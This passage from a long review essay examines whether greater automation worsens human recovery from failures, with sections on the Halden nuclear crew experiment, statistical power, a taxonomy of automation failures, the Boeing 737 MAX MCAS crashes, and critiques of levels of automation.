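In that experiment, the less automated aid caused the worse failure because people depended on it to direct their attention. A designer who had chosen highlighting because it was lower on the scale would have made matters worse. The number of failures may help explain why Griffiths and her colleagues got a different result. Their students faced six failures, which gave them a chance to learn that highlighting could miss things, while people who face only one have no such warning.

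Cockpit evidence fits the original prediction more closely. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025), pilots reacted faster with automatic control of engine thrust switched off than in fully automated flight. Recordings of their brain activity also suggested that they were more alert, and their mental workload did not rise significantly. If this holds more widely, giving a person back one part of a task can keep them involved without adding much mental workload.

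Workload doesn't always fall steadily as automation rises. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people directed robots at three levels of autonomy. They rated their workload much lower at full automation, but their ratings at the two lower levels did not differ significantly. Under the 2014 method, this result would score −.816, the worked example's score with the sign reversed, even though sharing control with the robot had not measurably reduced workload.

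Recent meta-analyses mostly address different questions. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of partially automated driving because earlier findings were mixed. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, found that adaptive automation, which shifts work between people and machines as conditions change, reliably lowers workload and moderately improves performance. That supports changing the division of work over time, which is different from choosing a fixed degree of automation. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance across 87 studies. This makes it more plausible that a loss of awareness could harm recovery, but an association across many kinds of task can't establish that automation causes the harm.

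Results on awareness also depend on how researchers measure it. In a recent experiment, 45 people did several tasks at once at five levels of automation, and their awareness scores rose with the level, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The scores came from a questionnaire that adds people's ratings of their understanding and their available attention, then subtracts their rating of the attention the task demands. Automation that makes a task less demanding can therefore raise the score even if people understand the situation no better.

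People's own judgments may also be wrong. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a driving study from Macquarie University. Drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving for themselves.

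## Do the predictions hold for trained professionals?

Most of the evidence for the routine-failure trade-off comes from students who had only just learned their task. The trade-off could be weaker or stronger for plant operators, airline pilots and air traffic controllers. In real work, automation often fails for reasons that an experienced person can anticipate, such as bad weather. In most experiments failures are random, so students can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. However, a professional may have used the same equipment for years without seeing it fail, and so has more reason to stop checking it than a student has after an hour.

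Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. They accepted that the trade-off might hold for simple tasks, but saw no pattern in those four. The table shows some of the scores they took from the meta-analysis. A positive score means performance or awareness was better with more automation, and a negative score means it was worse.

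| Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | no score | no score |
| Military personnel routing drones | −.82 | no score | 0 |
| Military personnel scheduling drones | 0 | no score | 0 |

Much of the table is blank. Only the controllers have a score for return-to-manual performance, and it is zero, so the lack of a pattern in how professionals recover is based on a single score. Because so many scores are missing, it also means little that the 2014 team found no effect of expertise.

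The evidence on trained professionals comes mainly from the controllers and the pilots. The two drone experiments add little, because one had six participants, the other had three per condition, and neither task was the participants' ordinary work.

### Controllers and pilots

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid for detecting conflicts, which are cases where aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without the aid.

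The benefit was statistically significant (p = .01), but the loss was not (p = .14). The controllers always used the less reliable aid last, when they had the most practice, so the comparison may understate the loss. They may also have been tired by then, which would make the loss look larger.

The zero for recovery is correct because the loss wasn't significant. The zero for routine performance is harder to understand, since a significant benefit over manual work should have scored 1. The 2014 team may have scored only the experiment with the inaccurate aid, but they gave no explanation. Changing this score to 1 would raise their average for routine performance from .51 to .57. The table would then show that the controllers gained from the aid in normal use, as the trade-off predicts.

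The pilots took part in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, which used a full-scope simulator, one that reproduces the whole workplace. Their score of 1 reflects only the benefit of correct advice, not the harm that wrong advice did. The 2014 team cited the experiment as an example of the trade-off but gave it no awareness score. That score would probably have been negative, because elsewhere the team counted following wrong advice as lost awareness.

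So these professionals showed something close to both halves of the trade-off, at least when the automation failed by giving bad advice. Neither experiment provides much evidence about what happens when the automation stops working altogether and a trained crew has to take over.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The best-known attempt to fill the gap is Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020; online 2019). It reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme in Norway, collected the data in 2002 and had not planned the experiment as a test of the trade-off.

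Eight crews of three operators worked with computerised procedures, which are checklists on a screen. Each crew used four versions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. In every run, a relief valve stuck open. Relief valves let steam out of a reactor when the pressure gets too high, and a valve that won't close again keeps releasing it. Each run had three phases:

1. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the pressure relief system. They opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which operate the relief valves, and checked that each relief valve closed as expected. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve open. The procedure software could not continue, and the crew had to shut off the line with a separate block valve.
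2. A fault elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or a stopped cooling pump, brought the relief system into use. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically. This opened the relief valves again and exposed the same fault.

The runs differed in which valve stuck and what went wrong in the second phase. The experimenters randomly paired these variants with the four degrees of automation.

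The trade-off predicts that as automation increased, crews would cope worse with the valve and understand the situation less well. They didn't cope measurably worse, and their awareness scores rose, although their own ratings fell.

| Measure | Change as automation increased | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant change | not reported |
| Task performance | No significant change | not reported |
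| Workload | No significant change | not reported |
| Situation awareness questionnaire | Better | 11% |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | 20% |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | 41% |

The percentages are calculated from test statistics in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning. Each percentage is the share of the variation in scores associated with the degree of automation, after removing stable differences between operators.

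The two researchers defend the awareness result with a larger figure, 30% (p = .01), which comes from a test for a straight-line trend across the four versions. The 11% (p = .05), 20% and 41% figures all come from tests for any difference among the versions. Testing for a trend is reasonable, since the trade-off predicts one. But when the same kind of test is used for all three results, the one that contradicts the trade-off is weaker than the two that agree with it.

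### Could eight crews have revealed a loss?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Three of the four had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis. They welcomed a study with professionals, but thought it had too many weaknesses to support its conclusion.

One weakness is low statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Suppose a more automated version slows crews by 15 seconds on average, and the slowdown has a standard deviation of 30 seconds across crews. A direct comparison of the two versions with eight crews would detect the slowdown less than a quarter of the time. Wickens and colleagues argue that before claiming there is no effect, researchers must show that their study could have found one.

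The performance tests may also have had less data behind them than the other tests. The statistics for the awareness scores and the ratings fit an analysis of 22 individual operators, while critics count only eight measurements of performance for each version, one per crew. The figure of 22 also slightly overstates the amount of data, because three people who go through the same events in one control room don't give independent results. The awareness result and the ratings are therefore both less certain than they look.

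The two researchers stood by their scepticism in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They fairly objected to calculating power from the observed results, because such a figure only restates the p-value. They also reanalysed the data with equivalent results from two more test scenarios in the same series. The enlarged analysis had a reported power of .94 and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70).

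This is a good answer to the charge that the study was too small, and a critic who repeated the charge in 2024 ignored it. It doesn't settle the matter, though, because power is always calculated for an effect of a particular size. Data with a 94% chance of revealing a large loss may have a poor chance of revealing a small one. If the extra scenarios used the same crews, they made each crew's average more precise but did not add crews to the sample. The two researchers suspect that any losses outside the laboratory are trivially small, which is easier to defend than the claim that there are none.

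### What the awareness questionnaire measured

At the end of each run, the operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Plant experts had judged the same readings beforehand. The researchers scored each answer as either agreeing or disagreeing with the experts.

Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know which readings matter, such as a valve's position, without knowing what they currently are. They think the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant, which licensed operators have anyway. Other critics add that the questions came too late. By the end of a run, a crew might have worked out what had happened, even if they had not understood it when they needed to.

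The usual alternative is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask people what is going on, but the Halden researchers wanted to avoid interrupting the work. They had earlier tracked operators' eye movements to see whether they looked at the important displays, and in two studies these scores correlated with an established awareness measure at about .5 in absolute value. Scoring the recordings by hand took too long, so they developed the questionnaire to capture some of the same information more quickly. Questionnaire scores also responded to changes of scenario in another Halden experiment, on teamwork. As for timing, the researchers argue that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the run, so the operators didn't have to remember one isolated event.

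However, the eye-tracking results support eye tracking as a measure, not a questionnaire about importance. The fault's recurrence probably made the events easier to remember, but it also gave crews three chances to understand the fault before anyone asked them about it. The scores suggest that operators with more automation agreed more closely with the experts about what had mattered. They can't show whether those operators knew the valve was open when it first stuck, which is the kind of awareness the trade-off is about.

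The two researchers have a point when they accuse their critics of a double standard, because some of the awareness measures in the 2014 meta-analysis were at least as indirect as the researchers' own questionnaire. But that is a reason to doubt both sides' awareness results.

The nuclear analysis tested the change within each crew, as it should when the same crews use every version. One critic noted that the 95% confidence intervals for the four versions overlapped a good deal, and took this as a sign that awareness might not have differed. That overlap means little in this design. If three crews take 10, 20 and 30 minutes with one version and 12, 22 and 32 with another, the two ranges overlap almost completely, even though every crew was two minutes slower with the second.

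Some defenders of the trade-off say that higher awareness wouldn't count against it even if the measure were sound. More automation can free people to look around, especially when they have no other work to do, and a few laboratory experiments have also found that awareness rises. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction much weaker, because designers learn very little from being told that awareness may go up or down.

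### What the operators reported

The operators' own ratings are the experiment's most direct support for the trade-off. As automation increased, they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the software. Wickens and colleagues complain that the nuclear paper plays these results down. Another researcher has argued that the ratings may be an early warning. Experts adjust how they work when the load rises, for example by postponing less urgent jobs, and they may sense that they are close to their limit before their performance suffers.

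The reply is that the trade-off makes predictions about performance, workload and awareness, so operators' opinions of the automation can't test it. Operators might also have disliked the software because it was new to them, or given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

The nuclear operators reported problems that the performance measures didn't detect. They may have disliked the new software, or they may have been mistaken. Drivers in the Macquarie University study misjudged their own readiness, but they were overconfident, whereas the operators reported problems. The operators may also have worked harder to compensate, although their workload ratings didn't rise significantly. Or eight crews may have been too few for the effect on performance to show. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't justify dismissing the ratings.

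### Surprise, other tasks and routine performance

Every crew faced a stuck valve in all four runs. After the first run, they had good reason to expect another, and people usually detect later failures better than the first one. Critics suggest this could have hidden a real difference between the versions.

The two researchers answer that they randomised the order of the versions, so none had a systematic advantage, but they concede that a more carefully balanced order would have been good practice. They also say the crews did not simply learn the solution and repeat it. Some never found it, and others varied in when they used the block valve and how long they took.

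Randomising the order protects the comparison from bias, but only the first run could catch a crew unprepared. With eight crews and four versions, about two crews would have had each version first. Even in that run, the first phase gave the crew a chance to notice the fault before it became dangerous. The experiment is therefore a better test of how crews manage a known fault than of how they cope with an unexpected one. Wickens and colleagues also object that the valve failed, not the procedure software, which raises a wider dispute about what should count as an automation failure.

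The objection that the crews had no competing tasks, and so had little reason to lose track of their checklist, is much weaker. They also had to watch the rest of the plant and deal with leaks, electrical faults and a reactor shutdown, often while earlier problems were still unresolved. A laboratory experiment with two or three side tasks is hardly more demanding. Critics have also suggested that the procedure displays might have been clear enough to keep everybody informed, but nobody has tested that explanation on these crews.

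The lack of a measure of routine performance is more serious. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the experiment a zero for routine performance in their 2018 table, but Wickens and colleagues quote the later paper as saying that the study had no such measure. Without one, researchers can still study failures, but they can't tell whether the automation did enough for people to come to depend on it. If the most automated checklist saved a crew hardly any effort, there would be little reason to expect performance to drop when it stopped.

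An earlier experiment at a simulator run by the French electricity company EDF partly fills this gap. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, automated procedures made routine work more efficient there, with no detectable effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. The result is useful, but the experiment is a weak test of professional crews. The test statistics are consistent with only six participants, who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures. Most were engineers, although a table in the same talk lists them as licensed operators.

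### Two more studies from Halden

In 2009, Halden researchers looked for cases of crews falling out of the loop. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the performance data for unusually poor results and checked these against video recordings, interviews and the judgments of a plant expert who followed the crews during the run. They classed 17 cases as probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 as normal. After experts examined the 17 in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses of performance were absent.

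This is surprising if high automation generally leaves people unprepared. But all the crews worked with high automation, so the study can't show whether they would have done better with less. The study also relies on experts' judgments, made afterward, about why a crew did badly.

Levels of automation can also be hard to measure in realistic scenarios. For an older study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six such scenarios in 1998 by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to verify the sorting from the simulator's records. They counted how often and for how long automatic controllers, protection systems and programs acted, then subtracted the work operators did by hand. Different formulas gave conflicting answers, and none matched the experts' sorting. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

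That makes the trade-off hard to test in a whole plant, let alone use. If people can't agree which of two shifts was more automated, they can't say whether that shift recovered worse. The experiment with the stuck valve avoided this problem by changing only the procedure software, so its result applies only to that software, which is a small part of a nuclear plant's automation.

### What a null result can show

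The dispute is partly about whether the trade-off is a universal prediction or a claim about probability. The nuclear paper treats it as universal and argues that the burden of proof is on those who make the prediction, who should either demonstrate the effect in realistic settings or change the model. Defenders reply that more automation makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will be out of the loop when a failure comes, so a few contrary studies can't refute the claim.

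Defenders are right about the limits of a single small study. Suppose that more automation doubles the chance that a crew mishandles a failure, from 10% to 20%. If eight crews each face one failure with each version, there is about a 42% chance that they will mishandle no more failures with the more automated version than with the other. An experiment would need roughly 200 separate crews for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The nuclear experiment was less limited because it measured response times, which carry more information than a count of mistakes, but it still had the same problem.

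A probabilistic claim can still be tested, however. Doctors can find out whether a drug raises the risk of a stroke by giving it to enough people. If more automation makes slow recoveries more common, average recovery times should rise, and a large enough experiment that found no rise would be strong evidence against the claim. Defenders also list many things that can strengthen or weaken the effect, including the type of task, competing work, time on the job, training and the design of the display. These may all matter, but if they can be used to explain every null result afterwards, designers can't use the trade-off to predict problems in advance.

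The evidence from trained crews is thin. It doesn't justify telling a plant designer that a more automated procedure will slow down recovery, and eight crews are too few to show that there will be no loss. The two researchers' more careful conclusion, that realistic experiments have so far shown no reliable pattern, is fair. Their statement that the results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model" goes too far, because the operators' ratings gave it some support.

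Designers have to choose before the dispute is settled, and one possible mistake is more serious than the other. Training crews for a loss that never happens wastes some simulator time, while failing to prepare them for a real one could leave a valve open for several more minutes. That is a reason for crews to practise recovery without the automation, even if the trade-off remains unproven for professionals, but a much weaker reason to give up a useful degree of automation.

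### Would Bayesian statistics help?

A high p-value, such as .78, can occur because automation made no difference or because the study had too little data to detect a difference. It doesn't mean there is a 78% chance that automation made no difference.

For this reason, one commentator on the nuclear experiment has proposed using Bayes factors in new studies and to reanalyse the old ones with experts. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. If they are five times as probable when automation makes no difference as when it causes a loss, the factor in favour of no difference is 5. On the scale he suggests, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate, above 10 strong and above 100 very strong.

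Suppose the risk that a crew mishandles a failure is either 10% or 20%, and one of eight crews mishandles it. The chance of exactly that result is 38% if the risk is 10% and 34% if it is 20%. This gives a Bayes factor of about 1.1, so the result is almost worthless as evidence. If 8 of 80 crews mishandled the failure, the factor would be about 19, which is strong evidence for the lower risk.

The method would therefore show how much the existing studies have established, and the result might be uncomfortable for both sides. It can't get more information out of eight crews than their data contain. The nuclear paper also raises the concern that the result would depend on researchers' prior assumptions. Someone who expects a large loss will read a small observed difference as evidence against the trade-off, while someone who expects a small loss will find the same data inconclusive. Researchers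 could reduce the problem by agreeing on the size of the expected loss before they look at the data.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use licensed crews and several versions of the same software, each doing everything the previous one did and more. The experimenters would first measure routine performance for long enough that the crews came to rely on the software. Then the software would fail, once and without warning. Other crews could face a broken component that the software couldn't handle, which would show whether the two kinds of failure have different effects. The experimenters could interrupt only half the crews with questions about awareness, to find out whether the questions disturb the work.

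Such an experiment would need far more than eight crews. A crew can be properly surprised only once, so each version would need its own crews, and the researchers would lose the advantage of comparing each crew with itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half a standard deviation between two versions, they would need about 64 crews per version. With three operators to a crew, that is 384 people. A single laboratory is unlikely to find that many, but several power companies could run the same test during their operators' existing simulator training and pool the results.

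Before starting, both sides would have to agree on the smallest loss that would matter, say a 30-second delay in closing the block valve. The study would then estimate a range of plausible delays. If the whole range fell below 30 seconds, the trade-off would be too small to matter for this software, even if it was statistically significant. If the whole range fell above 30 seconds, the prediction would have held for professionals. If the range included 30 seconds, the study would need more crews.

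## What do accidents and real failures add to the evidence?

Experimenters choose how their automation will fail. Accidents could provide real failures that surprise professional crews, which most experiments lack. But the routine-failure trade-off is partly a prediction about failures, so researchers must agree on what an automation failure is before they can use accidents as evidence for or against it.

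### Narrow and broad failure

In the narrow sense, automation fails when it stops working or gives wrong output, as when an infusion pump's dosing software crashes or miscalculates a dose. In the broad sense, automation also fails when it works as designed in a situation its designers did not allow for. Suppose a blood pressure sensor comes loose and the software, reading a very low pressure, correctly calculates a large dose. The patient gets a drug he doesn't need, even though the software has no fault.

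Wickens went further in 2017 and counted as a failure any automation behaviour that the operator did not expect. By that definition, an autopilot's normal behaviour would be a failure if it surprised a trainee who misunderstood the system. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that a definition that is too narrow or too broad limits what a model of human performance can explain. If it is too narrow, the trade-off doesn't apply to many accidents, and if it is too broad, almost any bad outcome can count as evidence for the trade-off.

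The definition also determines whether the same two researchers' nuclear experiment tested the trade-off. Crews in that experiment handled a stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation. Wickens and colleagues think the experiment did not test the trade-off, because the valve was part of the plant and the automation under study was the procedure software. They say that in a proper test the software would have become unavailable, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical state of the relief system. They add that fault-management software that keeps working might well improve how people handle a fault.

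Endsley agrees with most of their criticisms of the experiment but disagrees with this one, accepting the stuck valve as representative of many real automation failures. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*, give a reason to agree with her. Operators care about what the automation does for them, so they regard any fault that deprives them of its support as an automation failure, even though an engineer may say that sensors and motors are not part of the automation proper. The stuck valve counts as such a failure because the procedure software could not continue.

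This seems the better view, but the experiment tested a fairly mild kind of broad failure, in which the software can't continue and the crew therefore has a reason to look for a fault. The results may not apply to more dangerous kinds, such as software that keeps acting on false information, which gives the crew no such hint and may make matters worse.

### Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy

Skraaning and Jamieson wanted to give experimenters a wider choice of realistic failures, so they sorted failures into three categories, with a fourth for mistakes by people and organisations.

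| Category | What goes wrong | With the infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | One part of the automation breaks down, such as its hardware, programming or power supply. | The dosing software crashes. |
| Systemic automation failure | Sensors, equipment and control logic work badly together, or the automation runs outside the conditions it was designed for. | A loose sensor makes the software treat a fall in pressure that isn't happening. |
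| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design doesn't suit its users. It may hide what mode it is in, mislead them or divide authority badly. | The pump changes its dosing mode without showing the change. |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of poor training, fatigue or awkward controls. | A nurse turns off automatic dosing while wiping the panel. |

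Endsley objects that the categories overlap. Switching automation off by accident counts as a human slip, for instance, but a badly designed control may have caused it. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a 1972 crash near Miami. The crew were absorbed in a landing gear problem when a light force on the control wheel disengaged the function holding their altitude, and they did not hear the warning that followed. An investigator could classify this as a slip or as a design failure.

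She also points out that nobody has shown that people respond differently to different categories of failure. If they don't, the taxonomy matters little for the trade-off. After any failure, a pilot must stabilize the aircraft before looking for the cause. Pilots often do this by switching the automation off, which works only if they can tell which automation to switch off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

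Two 737 MAX airliners, flown by Lion Air in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines in 2019, crashed and killed 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift because their angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep.

According to van Paassen and colleagues, the original MCAS acted when three conditions held:

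- the measured angle of attack was above a threshold
- the autopilot was off
- the flaps, which extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted

It then adjusted the tail to push the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and did so again for as long as the conditions lasted.

On both flights a sensor wrongly reported a high angle of attack. Once the flaps were in and the autopilot was off, MCAS began to correct a stall that did not exist. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to treat any such fault with an existing checklist for runaway trim, the uncommanded movement of the tail. But the sensor fault also set off many alarms and instrument errors, so the pilots were already diagnosing several problems when MCAS acted. Their instruments did not show the angle of attack. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching that reading would have blamed the sensor,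 because the aircraft was climbing and gaining speed normally.

In the taxonomy, the MCAS failure is mainly systemic, because the software followed its specification but acted on bad input. It is also an interaction breakdown, because MCAS had a great deal of authority that the pilots could not easily see or redirect. A strict version of the narrow definition would exclude both crashes, which is a strong argument against using it. Its defenders could reply that pushing the nose down was wrong output, but if they judge output by the situation rather than the specification, their definition is no longer very narrow.

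The crashes support part of the trade-off. With the same broken sensor, a system that only warned of a stall would have given a false alarm. MCAS acted on the false reading, which made the fault far more dangerous.

However, the usual psychological explanation for the trade-off, that people fall out of the loop, fits these accidents poorly. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the pilots were flying by hand. The pilots were still following the flight, but they lacked information about one function that was counteracting their inputs.

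A fatal Turkish Airlines accident in 2009 is closer to the usual explanation. The automatic throttle reduced power because it had wrongly entered the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown, while the autopilot was acting to hold the aircraft on its approach path. The crew were supervising automation that was flying the aircraft, and two of its functions were working against each other.

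Boeing's revised MCAS now acts only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and it has not already acted during the same episode. One faulty sensor should therefore no longer be able to make it push the nose down repeatedly. A regulator who looked only at the level of automation would have missed this change, the most important one, because MCAS still acts without asking the pilot and so stays at much the same place on a ten-level scale.

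In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) wants displays to show the crew what the automation is trying to do, whether its data are valid, whether it is close to its limits and how to intervene. Showing that the sensors disagreed would have been useful on the 737 MAX. But better displays would not have removed the danger of letting software act repeatedly on data from one sensor.

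### Twenty-six accidents and incidents

Endsley uses a longer list of cases to answer the charge that the trade-off comes from artificial laboratory tasks. Gawron tabulated 26 aviation accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013, and Endsley sorted them by the problems the crews had.

| Problem | Share of the 26 events |
|---|---|
| Out of the loop or lacking situation awareness | 58% |
| Difficulty interacting with the automation | 36% |
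| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 27% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some events involved several problems. (The 36% must be slightly off, since nine events would be 35% and ten would be 38%.)

The list is good evidence that experienced crews, not just students in laboratories, lose track of automated aircraft, sometimes with fatal results. The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 suggest that military operators can also lose track of automation.

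The percentages are less trustworthy because most of the descriptions are only a few sentences long, and Endsley doesn't mention a second person sorting them independently. The entry for a 2005 runway overrun in Chicago describes pilots using reverse thrust too late and doesn't mention automation. The entry for an airliner that clipped trees near East Granby in 1995 mentions lost awareness but also a lack of vertical guidance, so more help from equipment might have prevented the accident.

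Other ways of counting give very different figures. Gawron quotes a 1996 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which lack of mode awareness (not knowing what mode the automation was in) was a factor in 6% of reports. The reviewers suspected this was too low, because pilots can't easily report something they were unaware of. She also reproduces a survey of literature, accident reports and expert opinion in which about 2% of citations concerned pilots being out of the loop. These sources measure different things, so they don't refute Endsley's 58%, but they show how much such a figure depends on the choice of material.

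### The missing denominator

The proposed trade-off is that crews become more likely to lose track of events as automation increases. A list of accidents can show that crews sometimes lose track, but showing that the likelihood rises also requires knowing how many times an accident could have happened.

Gawron chose her cases as examples of problems with automation, so we should expect automation to feature in them. Her table does not include the number of flights that ended safely or assign levels of automation. Even a list that gave levels could mislead, as these invented figures for two fleets show.

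| | Less automated fleet | More automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents after an automation failure | 4 | 8 |
| Flights | 1 million | 4 million |
| Accidents per million flights | 4 | 2 |
| Automation failures | 100 | 80 |
| Failures that ended in an accident | 4% | 10% |

The more automated fleet was half as dangerous per flight, although someone who saw only the first row would conclude that it was twice as dangerous. But once the automation failed, its crews were two and a half times as likely to crash as those in the less automated fleet, which is what the trade-off predicts. If the more automated fleet had experienced 400 failures instead of 80, the same eight crashes would have followed only 2% of failures and would count against the prediction.

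The count therefore has to include failures that crews recovered from, which are the easiest to miss. Three of Gawron's entries involve confusion between angle and rate of descent on the Airbus A320. Near Gatwick in 1988, an aircraft in the wrong mode almost landed three miles short. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error only after the aircraft had gone well below its proper path. Near Strasbourg in 1992, a crew apparently selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed. Nobody knows how many other crews made the same mistake and corrected it within seconds, so these cases can't show how likely a crew was to recover.

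The same gap weakens another of Endsley's arguments. She doubts that the kind of automation failure matters, partly because she sees no clear difference in outcome between kinds in Gawron's cases. But most of those cases were included because they ended badly or nearly did. If crews usually recovered easily from one kind of failure, that kind would seldom appear.

Airlines could fill part of the gap by logging every unexpected action or loss of automation, which functions were on at the time, and how long the crew took to recover. Comparing flights in the same type of aircraft would avoid some of the differences between old and new fleets. Pilots choose how much automation to use partly according to weather and workload, so the comparison would not be a fair experiment. Still, the logs would provide much more direct evidence about the prediction than another list of crashes.

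### The failures that experiments use

In experiments, researchers know how many people faced each failure and how many coped, so they can calculate how often people cope. But the failures tested lack variety. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and matched 93 automation failures to Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy, with some failures fitting more than one category.

Of these, 82 were interaction breakdowns in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. In another count, 22 were in take-over scenarios, where a driver has to resume control. Elementary failures could have caused these. Only two were systemic failures, the category that best fits the 737 MAX.

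The result partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson, who had suspected that experimenters relied almost entirely on sudden, unexplained losses of function. Hidden modes were far more common in driving research. But the result supports their wider complaint, because many of the studies used similar take-over scenarios. Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons for this similarity, including convenience, limited resources and the difficulty of guessing how new technology will fail.

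A driver's reaction time to a take-over request in the laboratory is a poor guide to how well a crew would recover from failures like those on the MAX, and testing more drivers would not make it a better one. A driver who hears the request knows that they must take over, but the MAX crews got a mass of conflicting alarms and had to work out which system was at fault. Researchers at Halden have begun to study systemic failures with nuclear operators. They want to establish whether such failures cause operators difficulty in realistic simulators before testing ways to help.

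## What do levels leave out of how people and machines work together?

A level of automation shows how a person and a machine divide the work, but very little about whether they can do it together. The pilots of the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 could not have predicted what MCAS would do, because Boeing had not told them it existed. Shneiderman (2020) notes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the manual did not describe the system and that pilots had no training in overriding it. A level would record that MCAS acted without approval, but not that the pilots knew nothing about it. Critics of levels think gaps like this one matter more than where a system belongs on a scale.

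### The charge of oversimplification

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, make seven objections to levels:

- Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as if they were equivalent.
- They don't always form an order.
- They ignore the setting. A home thermostat needs no help in a living room, but it isn't built to work outdoors in Antarctica.
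- They encourage designers to think of work as a sequence of steps when much of it happens at once.
- They cover the division of work but not teamwork.
- They don't start from people's needs, so designers must separately require that a machine be usable and understandable.
- They give engineers little help in turning an analysis of the work into software.

The last two objections are weak against a scale that only describes systems, since a description can be good without explaining how to design them. They do count against using levels as a design method. The objection about teamwork is more serious, because teamwork could improve or worsen performance while the level stays the same.

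Bradshaw and colleagues also separate two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can look after itself, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. The early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than NASA let them use. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a failure would have been so costly. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

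The ten-level scale of 1978 mostly tracks self-directedness. A pump that doses well but waits for approval is at level 5, and a cruder pump that doses without waiting for approval is at level 7. A buyer who takes the higher level to mean greater capability will choose the worse pump.

### The substitution assumption

Someone who allocates tasks from a list may assume that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. Critics call this the substitution assumption, or the substitution myth. It implies, for example, that when a pump takes over dosing, a nurse keeps her old job minus one task.

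Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that substituting one part of a system for another generally works only when the parts don't interact and don't wear appreciably. A hospital can replace a light bulb with another without retraining anyone. But a nurse and a pump interact, because her next step depends on what the pump shows, and the pump's next step depends on what she enters. Once the pump sets the dose, she has to choose its limits, watch for wrong doses and be ready to take over, and some of that work didn't exist before.

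Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams, who had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. The teams had to rearrange the display before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window up. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A list of tasks that had moved from people to the machine would have left out this work, because the equipment had created it.

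In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) used this point to criticize the whole tradition that began with the Fitts list. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that such methods count who does what, while the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A more refined list would have the same fault, so they proposed a different question about people and machines: "How do we make them get along together?"

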